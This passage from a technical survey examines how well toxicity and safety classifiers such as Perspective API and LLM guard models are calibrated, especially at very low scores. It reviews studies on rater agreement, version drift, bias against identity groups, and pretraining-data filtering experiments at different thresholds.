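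A base rate of 10% is realistic. Wu and Resnick estimated that 7.75% of comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. Perspective's scores for ordinary comments should therefore be too high even if Jigsaw's calibration worked perfectly.

### How often raters agreed

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest comparison with human judgement. In the study, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, with five raters per comment. The sample included comments from every 0.1-wide band of Perspective scores. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher.

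The paper gives Perspective's accuracy in each score band at a threshold of 0.75. In bands below the threshold, every error is a toxic comment that Perspective passed, so the error rate equals the share of toxic comments. In bands above it, the accuracy equals that share. The band from 0.7 to 0.8 contains the threshold, so its accuracy doesn't determine the share.

| Perspective score | Comments (approximate) | Toxic according to raters |
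|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 5,400 | 2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5,400 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 5,400 | 7% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10,800 | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10,800 | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 16,100 | 19% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 16,100 | 24% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 21,500 | – |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10,800 | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5,400 | 51% |

The scores rank comments well, since the toxic share rises with each measured band. The two lowest bands contain about 110 and 270 toxic comments, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

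Read as probabilities, the scores are too high in every measured band above 0.1. They might be accurate in the lowest band, where the toxic share is 2%, if they average 0.02 there. If they were spread evenly across that band, they would average 0.05, which is two and a half times too high.

A half-toxic calibration set explains only part of this. A different base rate would multiply the odds by the same factor at every score, but here the factor falls from about 0.3 in the second band to about 0.05 in the highest, taking the middle of each band as its score. On log-odds axes, the points lie roughly on a line two-thirds as steep as the diagonal. If that line continued to the lowest scores, it would cross the diagonal at a score of about 0.006, and scores below that would be too low. Comments scoring 0.0001 would be toxic about four times as often as their score implies. The study doesn't test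 this, and the line may well bend, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that scores near zero are too high just because scores above 0.1 are.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the scores with the raters' average judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.12 in the lowest band and 0.55 in the highest. The agreement at low scores is weak evidence of calibration, because two numbers close to zero cannot differ by much.

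The 2% depends on who rates the comments and how researchers combine the ratings. Only 28% of the comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic" got that rating from all five raters. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.48 times as high for raters who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not.

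### Toxic text with low scores

Some toxic comments score much lower than they should. Kumar and colleagues examined the 100 comments that Perspective scored furthest below the raters. Identity attacks against minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39% of them, political messages 17%, and threats of violence or rape 9%. Unusual spelling can also lower a score, as with one profane phrase that scored 0.93 with normal spacing and 0.21 as a single word.

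Hartmann and colleagues cite further studies in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers can recognize only with background knowledge. They also report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. The score for a long web page therefore reflects only its opening.

None of this shows how common such errors are among all low-scoring comments, because the researchers chose these 100 comments as the worst cases in a sample of more than 100,000.

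### Different platforms and versions

Wu and Resnick measured the calibration of Perspective's scores separately for three platforms, using 3,460 comments on news stories from August 2021 (1,144 from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter and 1,162 from YouTube). On all three, the fitted calibration curve lies entirely below the diagonal, so the scores were higher than the actual frequency of toxic comments. The size of the error differed by platform.

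The left ends of these curves are weak evidence about the lowest scores. Wu and Resnick fitted the curves by Platt scaling on the raw scores, so the curves would level off at the left even if the true frequency kept falling. Wu and Resnick also don't report how many of the 3,460 comments scored below 0.1.

In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective had begun to return much lower scores for many comments. They rescored the August 2021 comments with the new version and fitted new curves. The comments and labels were the same but the scores were lower, so comments with any given score were now toxic more often than before. The new scores were closer to the true frequencies of toxicity, but adding up either version's scores as if they were probabilities overestimated the number of toxic comments on every platform.

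Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured such changes on a much larger scale in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They rescored the sentences that Gehman and colleagues had published in 2020, each split into a prompt for a language model to continue and the rest of the sentence. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts dropped below 0.5, while 232 rose above it. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

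The largest increases were for prompts containing profanity or slurs, often in unusual spellings or compound words. The five that rose most had scored between 0.03 and 0.21 in 2020, and between 0.57 and 0.91 in 2023. The largest decreases went the other way across almost the whole scale:

| Prompt about | Score in 2020 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club | 0.87 | 0.01 |
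| The mother of a man named Ajay Singh | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Developing an internet-connected product | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Arthropods | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In 2020, a data filter with a threshold of 0.05 would have kept at least one of the profane prompts and removed all four harmless ones. In 2023, it would have removed that profane prompt and kept three of the four harmless ones. The later version clearly ranks these examples better. But they are the most extreme cases, and Pozzobon and colleagues collected no new human labels, so the comparison measures how much the scores changed but not their overall accuracy.

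The changes also affected published rankings. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, uses Perspective to measure how often each model writes toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of HELM's 37 models when the benchmark was only about six months old, and found that 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. Jigsaw had a group for announcing updates but said there that it could not announce every one.

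After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old text with it or check which version produced a given score. To preserve some record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

### Identity, dialect and language

Harmless text about minorities often gets scores that are too high. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Gehman and colleagues cite several studies in which toxicity detectors also scored text in African American English as too toxic, partly because the detectors rely heavily on individual words.

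*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines slurs that their target groups have reclaimed. Using 100 texts for each slur, it compares Perspective's identity-attack score with the share of annotators who considered a text hate speech. The annotators judged each text twice, once as if its author belonged to the group and once as if the author did not. Perspective gives the same score in both cases because its only input is the text. The gap between score and human judgement differed by slur, with comparatively high scores for texts containing the n-word. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, since an identity attack is not quite the same as hate speech.

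Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured calibration by group directly. The classifier was not a deployed one but a small language model that Surana trained on 160,000 online comments, of which about 8% were toxic. On 20,000 test comments its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.013, far better than that of any guard model discussed below. For comments that mention no identity group it was 0.010. For every group, the error was higher:

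| Comments mentioning | Number | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No identity group | 18,217 | 0.010 |
| Women | 566 | 0.039 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 |
| White people | 276 | 0.087 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 |
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 |

Part of this difference comes from the small size of some groups. ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error, so it tends to be too high for small samples. With 83 comments and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a noticeable error. The groups with several hundred comments are better evidence, and their errors are about four to nine times that of the comments without an identity term.

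In Surana's results, harmless comments that mention white people had an average score of 0.214, so at least one in eight of them must score above 0.1, a common threshold for data filters. Giving small groups more weight in training lowered the average to 0.129 but pushed 3.8% of these comments above 0.99. It also raised the gap in expected calibration error between these comments and those without an identity term from 0.077 to 0.232. Temperature scaling couldn't help, because the best single temperature was 1, which leaves the scores as they are.

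There is much less evidence for individual languages. Perspective covered 18 languages, but none of these studies compares its scores with how often text in each language is toxic. In Pozzobon and colleagues' study, the prompts whose scores dropped the most suggest that the 2020 version scored unfamiliar names and foreign words as too toxic, even within English text.

### Overconfident guard models

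*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guard models on twelve datasets: seven of users' prompts, four of chatbots' responses and one of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. The other models' averages ranged from 16.1% to 28.5% on prompts and 17.8% to 28.0% on responses.

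Most of the calibration error came from overconfidence. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%, and were wrong more often than that confidence implies. WildGuard was poorly calibrated even where it classified well, with an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9% on prompts with jailbreak attacks.

The study measures confidence in whichever verdict the classifier gives. A text with a harm score of 0.0001 and one with a score of 0.9999 both count as 99.99% confident predictions, so they fall into the same bin. An ECE calculated this way cannot show whether the errors come from harmless texts with very high scores or harmful texts with very low ones.

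The HarmBench prompts are all harmful requests, so every misclassified prompt is a harmful one that scored below 0.5. Llama-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) on these prompts was 68.1%. An ECE that high is possible only if the model classified many of them as safe, and because Llama-Guard is usually overconfident, it probably gave a large share of them very low scores. Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had much lower ECEs on the same prompts, at 8.8% and 6.3%. This suggests that one guard model's lowest scores can include many harmful requests of a kind that another model recognizes.

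Recalibration helped only a little. The researchers fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it to all other datasets. Llama-Guard's average error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%, while MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It feeds the model a blank space, treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and removes that bias from every prediction. This lowered the error on prompts for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. No method brought any model's average below 10%.

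Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got much better results from temperature scaling than the earlier study. Hu used about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful, and fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose language models on half of the items. On the other half, scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The results were probably better because Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on the same mixture of items, while the earlier study applied its temperatures to new datasets. A developer who filters web pages with a temperature fitted to chatbot prompts is doing what the earlier study did.

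The best temperatures in Hu's test ranged from 2.7 to 9. They fit most items but greatly raise the lowest scores. A temperature of 2.7 raises a score of 0.0001 to 0.03, and a temperature of 9 raises it to 0.26. Even if 0.26 were the right probability for a collection in which half the items are harmful, the corrected probability would be about one in 2,800 for a collection in which 0.1% are harmful.

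In Hu's test, four dedicated guard models had an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guard models raised fewer false alarms but missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma, whose rules cover only four types of harm, missed 50.2%. Hu's reliability diagrams start at a confidence of 0.5, so they don't show how low the missed items scored.

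*Safety Reconstructed* reports an average expected calibration error for LLaDA-Guard that is more than a third lower than Qwen3Guard's 0.1384. LLaDA-Guard's developers trained it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and they convert its output to a probability by assuming that both are equally common. As with Perspective, the resulting probabilities apply to a collection in which half the content is harmful.

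### Scores that cluster near 0 or 1

Some newer classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which affects their scores. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their guard model with seven others on 3,195 requests to chatbots and 4,338 responses. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe items. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and 93.2% of the harmful responses, compared with 66.1% and 65.7% for the next best model in each case.

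Ovalle and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how reasoning models produce scores. They took each reasoning model's score from the probabilities for the first word of its verdict, and these scores were close to 0 or 1. This is probably because the written reasoning has already determined the verdict, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to one word, even when the reasoning is wrong.

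DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, flagged 8.6% of the safe requests by default. Meeting the 5% limit on false alarms required raising the threshold into the cluster near 1, where false alarms and real violations had almost the same scores. The model caught 87.3% of harmful requests at a 10% limit but only 46.6% at a 5% limit.

The same problem could arise with low scores. If a reasoning model wrongly labels a harmful request as safe in its reasoning, that request probably scores close to 0, along with thousands of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would then recover few of the missed requests. Ovalle and colleagues did not measure this, since their comparison stops at thresholds that flag 10% of the safe items. At those thresholds, Iris Content Guard still missed 169 of 1,479 harmful requests and 26 of 1,040 harmful responses. They don't report how far below the thresholds these items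 scored.

Iris Content Guard gives separate scores for 14 categories of harm, and its training shows how much a low score can depend on labelling choices. The developers marked each harmful text as negative in at most one unrelated category and left the other unlabelled categories out of the loss. A text labelled as fraud often involves other illegal activities too, so treating every unlabelled category as negative would have taught the model to score such texts near 0 for illegal activities. The developers also trained the model on 106,978 texts with no labels, using the averaged probabilities of a larger model as targets, so the low scores for those texts imitate the larger model's estimates.

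The training labels are too uncertain to support precise low probabilities. A panel of language models produced them, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

### What providers say about their scores

Providers claim less about their moderation scores than many users assume. OpenAI's guide describes its scores only as a measure of "confidence". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* excluded commercial moderation services from its tests because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

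Jigsaw described Perspective scores in a way that encouraged a stronger interpretation. Kumar and colleagues describe the score as the likelihood that an audience would perceive a text as toxic, and Pozzobon and colleagues call it a probability. Neither description mentions the half-toxic dataset, and the score is easy to misread without that information.

Iris Content Guard's developers make no claim about frequencies. They describe the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and advise teams to choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

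Some services show no score. Instagram warns users who are about to post a comment similar to ones that others have reported. To test this warning, Kumar and colleagues posted 200 comments by hand from an account without followers. It appeared for 41 of the 150 comments that raters had found very toxic and for none of the 50 benign ones. With only a yes-or-no answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the other 109 toxic comments just missed the threshold or scored near zero.

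### How far the measurements reach

| Study | Items | Lowest range reported | Items in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 0 to 0.1 | About 5,400, of which 2% toxic |
| Wu and Resnick | 3,460 comments | A fitted curve without bands | – |
| Pozzobon and colleagues | About 99,000 sentences, without new labels | 0 to 0.25 | 48,600 after rescoring |
| Surana | 20,000 comments | 0 to 0.067, the lowest of 15 equal bins | Not stated |
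| Hu | About 1,400 items | Low and high scores combined | – |
| Ovalle and colleagues | 7,533 requests and responses | Everything below the threshold that flags 10% of safe items | About 1,700 requests, of which 169 harmful |

None of these studies gives a separate figure for scores below 0.01, the range where data filters such as the one in *Deep Ignorance* keep most of their documents. The lowest score band with both human labels and a known size is ten times as wide as that range.

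Existing data could narrow the gap a little. Kumar and colleagues have published their labelled comments. If the scores in their lowest band are spread evenly, about 540 comments score below 0.01, and about three of those would be toxic if the scores were calibrated. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a toxic share of 2% or 3%, but too small to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The 5.9 million scores that Hartmann and colleagues released could allow more precise estimates wherever the original datasets include reliable human labels, and they will remain usable after Perspective closes.

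## What happened when models were trained on data cut at low scores

Developers can learn something about low scores without labelling any documents, by training models on data filtered at different thresholds. If the scores below some point were noise, lowering the threshold past that point would remove documents at random. The dataset would shrink but the harmful share of it would stay the same, so the trained model should produce harmful output about as often as before.

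*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) compared an image generator trained on 7.94 million images, 1.2% of which a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe, with others trained on random subsets with the same unsafe share. Each model made 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. The model trained on the full dataset produced 20.6% unsafe images. The rate was 21.5% for the model trained on a million images, a difference that could be due to chance, and 23.5% for the one trained on only 100,000. Random removal therefore had little effect, except that extreme removal made the model slightly less safe.

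If cutting training data at a lower score makes a model produce less harmful output, the differences between low scores are probably not noise. They could still reflect something other than harm, such as a text's topic, dialect or quality.

### Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes the earliest of these experiments. DeepMind took C4, a large collection of web pages, and removed every document with a Perspective API score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the model. It then trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on what remained. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data went through it more times.

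The researchers then had each model write 25 short continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, as well as sets of 25 texts without a prompt. The table shows how often at least one text in a set of 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Threshold | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
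| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents, more than a third of C4, and toxic continuations became rarer in every column. Random removal would be very unlikely to do this. The rate rose only between the 0.2 and 0.1 thresholds without a prompt, from 9% to 11%, and from 3% to 8% with longer texts. Because it rose in both cases, the increase may be a quirk of one training run.

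The same classifier, Perspective, filtered the training data and scored the model's output. If Perspective scores harmless text about gay people too high, the filter removes such text, the model writes less of it, and measured toxicity falls even if the model is no less toxic.

Human ratings suggest that part of the improvement was real. At least three annotators judged each of 300 continuations per model, and the average human rating mostly fell with the average Perspective score. In a smaller test, the models continued tweets in African American English and in a dialect associated with white Americans. Filtering the training data at 0.05 lowered the average human toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for the African American English tweets and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the others. With only 100 continuations per group, neither drop is convincing alone, but the average of the two is about 2.2 standard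 errors from zero.

Among continuations that scored below 0.25, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was between 0.28 and 0.59, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Lower scores therefore tended to go with less toxic text, though this range is 25 times as wide as the region below 0.01. The order was less reliable among continuations that scored above 0.75, where the correlation was slightly negative for non-toxic prompts.

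After strong filtering, many of the remaining high scores were false alarms. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the model trained on unfiltered data and 30.2% of those from the model trained on data filtered at 0.05. When DeepMind combined several methods of reducing toxicity, annotators judged most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be harmless.

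### What the models lost

If the filter had removed documents at random, the models should have become about equally worse at predicting all kinds of text. The table shows the average loss per token on C4 test documents, where lower is better, and the accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Threshold | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
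|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

The threshold of 0.2 was very selective, raising the loss on toxic documents by 0.54 and on the least toxic ones by only 0.03. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the two losses by 0.24 and 0.15. About 60% of the documents below 0.1 score between 0.05 and 0.1, and the strictest filter had removed that kind of text from training, which may explain why its effect looks more like random removal. The LAMBADA result shows how much that filter hurt performance, since an unfiltered model less than a third the size reached 41.9%.

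Filtering also harmed the prediction of text about or by some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among four ethnic groups, it raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also harmed the prediction of tweets in African American English more than that of tweets in the white-aligned dialect. Perspective gives the tweets in African American English an average score of 0.36 and those in the white-aligned dialect 0.26. The order of the scores therefore partly reflects who wrote a text and whom it is about.

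*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also tested a threshold of 0.01 on the model's output instead of its training data. A separate classifier, trained on online comments, scored up to four continuations per prompt. The system returned the first one that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Toxic continuations fell from 87% to 31% after toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% after non-toxic prompts. This test is less circular, because Perspective graded the results but did not select them. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because choosing the lowest of four scores would help even without one.

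A threshold of 0.01 would also reject many harmless sentences. The paper calculates an upper bound on how much such a filter raises the loss on Wikipedia sentences, which is roughly proportional to the number of sentences the filter rejects. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound from 0.02 to 0.27 for sentences about male actors, so the filter would reject about 13 times as many of them. For sentences about African Americans, the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.24, or about fivefold. The DataComp counts showed a similar jump for image captions.

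### Removing the least toxic documents

In 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tried an inverse filter, which removed documents that Perspective scored below 0.06. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on another version of C4. The table compares each model with one trained on the unfiltered data.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 | Question answering | Identifying toxic text | Generating toxic text |
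|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 8% | +1.7% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.95 | 2% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 5% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 14% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 24% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 39% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Removing the lowest-scoring 8% of documents improved question answering and made toxic output more common, while removing the highest-scoring 5% or 14% had the opposite effects. No model in the study was trained on randomly reduced data, but the two ends of the scale can serve as controls for each other. If the scores were noise, it wouldn't matter which end the documents were removed from.

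The rise in toxic output is partly due to a higher share of toxic documents in the remaining data. If none of the removed documents were toxic, removing 7.8% of the collection makes the toxic share of the rest about 8.5% larger.

The gain in identifying toxic text is less certain, because each result comes from a single training run. The paper's tables list unfiltered C4 twice, with a score of 91.2 on one of the four tests in the first table and 93.1 in the second. The inverse filter made its largest gain on that same test, scoring 93.2. Averaged over all four tests, however, the two unfiltered results differ by only about 0.1 points, and the inverse filter scores 1.2 points above the unfiltered result in its own table.

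The paper doesn't describe the documents that scored below 0.06, but it reports that the more toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average. A classifier trained to recognize text like Wikipedia and books also rated them higher in quality than the least toxic ones. The lowest-scoring documents were therefore probably short texts, such as product lists, contact pages and event schedules, that contained little continuous prose.

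Removing low-quality text had effects partly similar to those of the inverse toxicity filter, which removed the text with the lowest toxicity scores. A quality filter that removed 9% of C4 raised question-answering results by 2.5% and toxic output by 7.3%. It barely changed toxicity identification, which stricter quality filters improved by up to 1.8%. The inverse toxicity filter helped most with academic questions (4.9%), common-sense questions (4.1%) and questions about books (3.8%), and slightly worsened results on questions based on web pages. This would make sense if the inverse filter mostly removed text with little information about people and events. Perspective was trained on online comments, so a text may score very low partly because it doesn't resemble a comment.

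The thresholds in the two Perspective studies are not comparable, even though both used C4. In DeepMind's version, 0.6% of pages scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 24% above 0.5 in the later study. DeepMind's version excluded every page containing a word from a list of obscenities, and the same filter would remove 21% of the later version. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because even if all the removed pages scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the remaining pages would too, six times DeepMind's figure.

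### A threshold of 0.0004

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, tested a filter for hate and explicit content at two thresholds. They trained the filter on labelled online comments, and most of its scores were close to either 0 or 1. At 0.0004, which they chose to remove even slightly toxic sentences, the filter removed about a third of the text. At 0.4, which they chose to limit how much text they lost, it removed about 6%.

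A model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained on text filtered at each threshold, and another on unfiltered text. The lower threshold generally gave better results on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of everyday scenes.

The paper mentions no control in which text was removed at random, but the unfiltered model is a reasonable substitute. Each model trained on at most 150 billion tokens, and the web portion of Dolma has more than two trillion, so randomly discarding a third of the documents would still have left far more text than the models used, with the same mixture of content. Randomly discarding a third of the sentences would have broken up the documents and probably made the model worse. The strict filter also broke up documents, yet the model improved, so the removed sentences were very unlikely to be a random selection.

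This doesn't mean that the removed sentences were toxic. A sentence could score above 0.0004 because it was a fragment of a menu or an advertisement in capitals, and removing such text could easily improve a model's general ability, which the benchmarks measure. Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality and toxicity filters removed largely different text, but their quality rules, such as one against paragraphs without final punctuation, would miss many kinds of poor writing.

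The experiment also can't show which scores were responsible for the benefit. About a quarter of the text scored between 0.0004 and 0.4, a thousandfold range. All of the benefit could have come from sentences scoring above 0.01, in which case the order within the low tail would be irrelevant. A third model, trained on data filtered at 0.01, would have helped settle this.

### Readmitting documents below 0.0105

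*Deep Ignorance* (2025) most directly tests whether low scores indicate harmlessness. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, and finally on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. In the last phase, 9.36% of the documents contained at least two of them. A strict version of the filter removed all of these documents. A milder version passed them to the biothreat classifier and removed only those with any part scoring above 0.0105, which made up 4.96% of all documents. Almost half of the documents with at least two terms, about 3.9 million, scored below the threshold.

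If the scores were noise, readmitting these documents would return a random half of the suspicious material, including about half of the hazardous papers. The model should then recover much of the knowledge that the strict filter removed. The table shows accuracy on two tests of biothreat-related knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%, and on four general benchmarks.

| Filter in the first phase | Filter in the last phase | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of both | General benchmarks |
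|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

In the main comparison, average accuracy was 29.9% with the strict filter in both phases and 30.4% when the mild filter replaced it in the last phase. That regained only about a twentieth of the accuracy lost to the strict filter. The last phase was an eleventh of the training, which limited how much the model could learn from the readmitted documents, but accuracy was still only 30.5% with the mild filter in both phases.

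The developers also replaced the documents removed by the mild filter with others that contained suspicious terms but scored below 0.0105. The model was therefore trained on even more of this low-scoring text, and it still showed little sign of hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the classifier separated hazardous papers from other biology text at a very low threshold.

The strict filter's benefit may still be larger than half a percentage point. The two tests have 868 and 1,076 questions, so each average has a standard error of about one point. The difference between the models could plausibly be as large as three and a half points, about a third of the strict filter's effect. Single runs also seem to vary considerably on general benchmarks. Accuracy on LAMBADA was 47.3% with the strict filter and 54.1% with the mild filter in the last phase, and it is hard to see why a few million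 biology documents would help a model finish ordinary passages.

The readmitted documents seemed to help with one kind of question. The developers had set aside 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On these, the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, the strictly filtered one 49.1%, and the one with the mild filter in the last phase 56.8%, which regained almost a third of the loss. A likely explanation is that models learn what a plausible answer looks like from ordinary biology papers, even if those papers contain little hazardous detail.

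The experiment provides little evidence on whether the order of scores below 0.0105 carries meaning, because the mild filter treated all those scores alike. The classifier also scored only documents with suspicious terms. That left out about 90% of documents, including most ordinary web pages, so the results don't show how it would rank such pages, for example a gardening page against a bus timetable.

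The developers also released a model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 2.02% of the documents in the last phase of training. So about three-fifths of the documents that the 0.0105 threshold removed in that phase must have scored between 0.0105 and 0.5. The paper's main experiments don't include this model, but its weights are public. Anyone could easily compare it with the 0.0105 model to test how much hazardous knowledge those documents added, much as Anthropic did for its own filter.

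### Unsafe images from filtered data

A filter can work well and still leave a model that produces harmful output. In the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the share of unsafe output rose with the share of flagged images in the training data:

| Flagged images in the training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The 16.6% in the first row could mean that the classifier had missed many unsafe images. To test this, the researchers used three more safety classifiers. A majority of the classifiers not used in the filtering called only 1.0% of the remaining images unsafe. If they were right, the filter had missed almost as many unsafe images as it had removed.

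The missed images can explain only a small part of the unsafe output. Raising the share of flagged images from 0% to 1.2% added 4.0 percentage points to unsafe output, so another 1.0% should add a little over three. When the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, unsafe output fell by 3.0 points, close to that estimate, but 13.6% of the output was still unsafe.

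The rest of the unsafe output seems to come from the model itself, which can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained for safety lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. The kind of training image also matters. Most experiments used AI-generated images, but a model trained on 1.5 million real web images, none of them flagged, produced 23.1% unsafe output. The rate of unsafe output is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter has missed.

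These classifiers output yes or no, but removing every image that any of them flags is similar to lowering a threshold. The first classifier flagged 1.2% of the images and at least one of the four flagged 14.7%, so their outputs differed on many images. Removing the first 1.2% lowered unsafe output by 4.0 points. Removing the other 13.5% lowered it by another 3.0 points, so those images were not a random selection, but the reduction per image was only about a fifteenth as large.

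The benefit of filtering was also fragile. When the researchers trained the model from the 0% row further on a small set of entirely safe real images, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 points. Contamination made a difference only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe at every level of contamination, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen no benefit from filtering.
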